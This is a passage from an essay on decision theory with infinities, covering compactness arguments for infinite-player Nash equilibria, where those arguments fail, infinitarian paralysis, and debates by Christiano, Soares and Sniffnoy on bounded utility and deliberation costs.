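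- Every finite selection of the formulae also belongs to the description of some problem that has a solution. The finite theorem usually supplies that solution.

By the compactness theorem, the infinite problem then has a solution too. The requirements concern only the finite theorem's statement, so its proof doesn't matter.

Nash's theorem extends in this way to games with infinitely many players, provided that each player has finitely many actions and a payoff that depends on only finitely many others. This covers some economic models in which generations overlap forever but only finitely many people are alive at once. The proof has five steps:

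1. Choose a small epsilon, and replace each player's mixed strategies with a finite list that includes a close match for every one of them.
2. Write formulae requiring each player to use exactly one strategy from their list, and to get within epsilon of the best payoff available against their neighbours' strategies. Each formula mentions only finitely many players.
3. Take any finite selection of formulae, and fix the strategies of all the players it does not mention. Nash's theorem gives the remaining players an equilibrium. If the lists are fine enough, rounding this equilibrium to listed strategies keeps everyone within epsilon of their best payoff.
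4. By compactness, the whole game has an equilibrium to within epsilon.
5. Repeat this for smaller and smaller values of epsilon. Some sequence of these near-equilibria converges for every player, and its limit is an exact equilibrium because payoffs are continuous.

Peleg's game, which has no equilibrium, does not meet the conditions, because a player benefits from choosing 1 only if finitely many players choose 1, and no formula about finitely many players can express this. The penalty in Satan's apple has the same problem, since it applies only if Eve takes infinitely many pieces.

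The method also fails for some problems about division. If n people must share a dollar with nothing left over and no envy, the solution is to give each person 1/n. Infinitely many people cannot share it this way, because equal shares of 0 leave the whole dollar left over, and equal positive shares add up to more than a dollar. The requirement that nothing is left over concerns all the shares at once, so no set of finite formulae can express it.

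Strict inequalities can also fail in the limit, because differences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink to 0. Gonczarowski and colleagues attribute the weakening of Afriat's theorem to this. A utility function for an infinite record of purchases must rank a bundle with more of everything strictly higher, and the formulae can guarantee that ranking only by fixing minimum gaps in utility. Afriat's theorem does not provide concave functions with those gaps.

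### Finite agents that may live in an infinite world

An agent with finite memory may still be uncertain about an infinite world. Hong and Russell note that physicists take seriously the hypothesis that space is infinite, in which case there are almost certainly infinitely many people. A small computer can store this hypothesis and give it a probability of 1%. If the computer ranks options by expected total welfare, and lives are good on the whole, then every option has an infinite expected total. This is true even if the probability is one in a trillion, so a finite machine can still face what Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis.

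The difficulty can arise even when every possible outcome is finite. In a St. Petersburg gamble whose prizes are years of life, every possible life is finite but the expected length is infinite. A reader of the forum post *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* had not seen how expected utility could be infinite in such a case, if each year has finite utility. Hong and Russell make a related point about Two Teams, where every outcome gives cakes to only finitely many people. If people who get no cake are never born, every possible population is finite. A version of the conflict remains, but its premises must be restated and may be easier to reject.

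Christiano says that practical questions turned him against unbounded utility before any impossibility proof did. He tried to work out how valuable it is to speed up technological progress and how bad it would be if an AI with the wrong goals took over the world. He couldn't find a sensible way to get coherent answers if utility was roughly proportional to population.

Christiano gives rough numbers to show why. There may be a 5% chance that a civilisation could compute with almost no energy and so support 10¹⁰⁰ times as many happy lives as we would otherwise expect. There may be a 1% chance that such a civilisation would also grow exponentially with the resources it gathered early on, making it larger still. Settling space faster might increase the value of the future by 1%, or by 100% if this less likely possibility dominates the calculation. Still larger universes are easy to imagine,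 and each can outweigh the last. He compares this to rearranging the outcomes of a St. Petersburg gamble until they support whatever conclusion one likes.

### Bounds, physics and the cost of thinking

Bounded utility prevents these possibilities from dominating an agent's decisions, since even 10¹⁰⁰ times as many lives can add no more than the utility remaining below the bound. Christiano expects any workable theory to have a similar effect, ranking outcomes with more flourishing lives higher within a given universe but not giving large universes extra weight just for their size.

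Soares is not convinced that ordinary reasoning about the cosmos already breaks down. He argues that errors would eventually limit how long a civilisation could keep computing, and that regions we can't reach should not affect our choices. Another reader of Christiano's proof suggested multiplying the greatest possible density of information by the volume of space and time that we can affect before the universe runs down. This would give a finite amount of information, and therefore a finite number of possible outcomes.

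This reply depends on being certain of the physics, because an agent that gives even a small probability to there being no limit may still face an infinite gamble. Christiano also does not see how to represent his beliefs with a finite list of outcomes, because he could keep naming possible universes without end. Even a known limit may be too high to prevent tiny chances of huge payoffs from determining the agent's choices. If at most 10¹⁰⁰ people can ever live, a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of reaching that number is worth as much as 10⁵⁰ lives for certain.

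Sniffnoy suggests that the time deliberation takes may solve the problem of choosing from infinitely many options. Larger numbers take longer to name, and at each moment a player has only finitely many ways to continue. This works best if utility is bounded. Suppose that naming a number with d digits gives a utility of 1 − 1/10ᵈ, and the time spent on each digit lowers utility by 0.001. The third digit adds 0.009, which is more than 0.001, but the fourth adds only 0.0009, so the player should stop at three. If the player's utility is instead the number itself, each further digit makes it about ten times larger for the same loss of 0.001, so naming another digit is always worthwhile.

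The game in *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* rules out this solution by refunding any utility the player loses while deciding. One reader thought this came close to reintroducing unbounded utility, since the refunds may have no limit. Sniffnoy later doubted the deliberation argument as well, because everything else the player could do with the time has bounded value too. The post also concedes that an AI may have so many strategies over its lifetime that an infinite set models them well.

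A known last step removes the failure in Satan's apple, the button and the stopping problem, which makes them the strongest cases for relying on finiteness. The strongest cases against it are the St. Petersburg gamble, where unlikely, large payoffs still dominate the decision after a cut-off, and populations whose size has no known limit. The fair lottery and the ranking of infinite worlds remain in dispute. No finite version of either produces the failure, but an agent that believes there really are infinitely many planets or people has no reason to prefer one cut-off to another.
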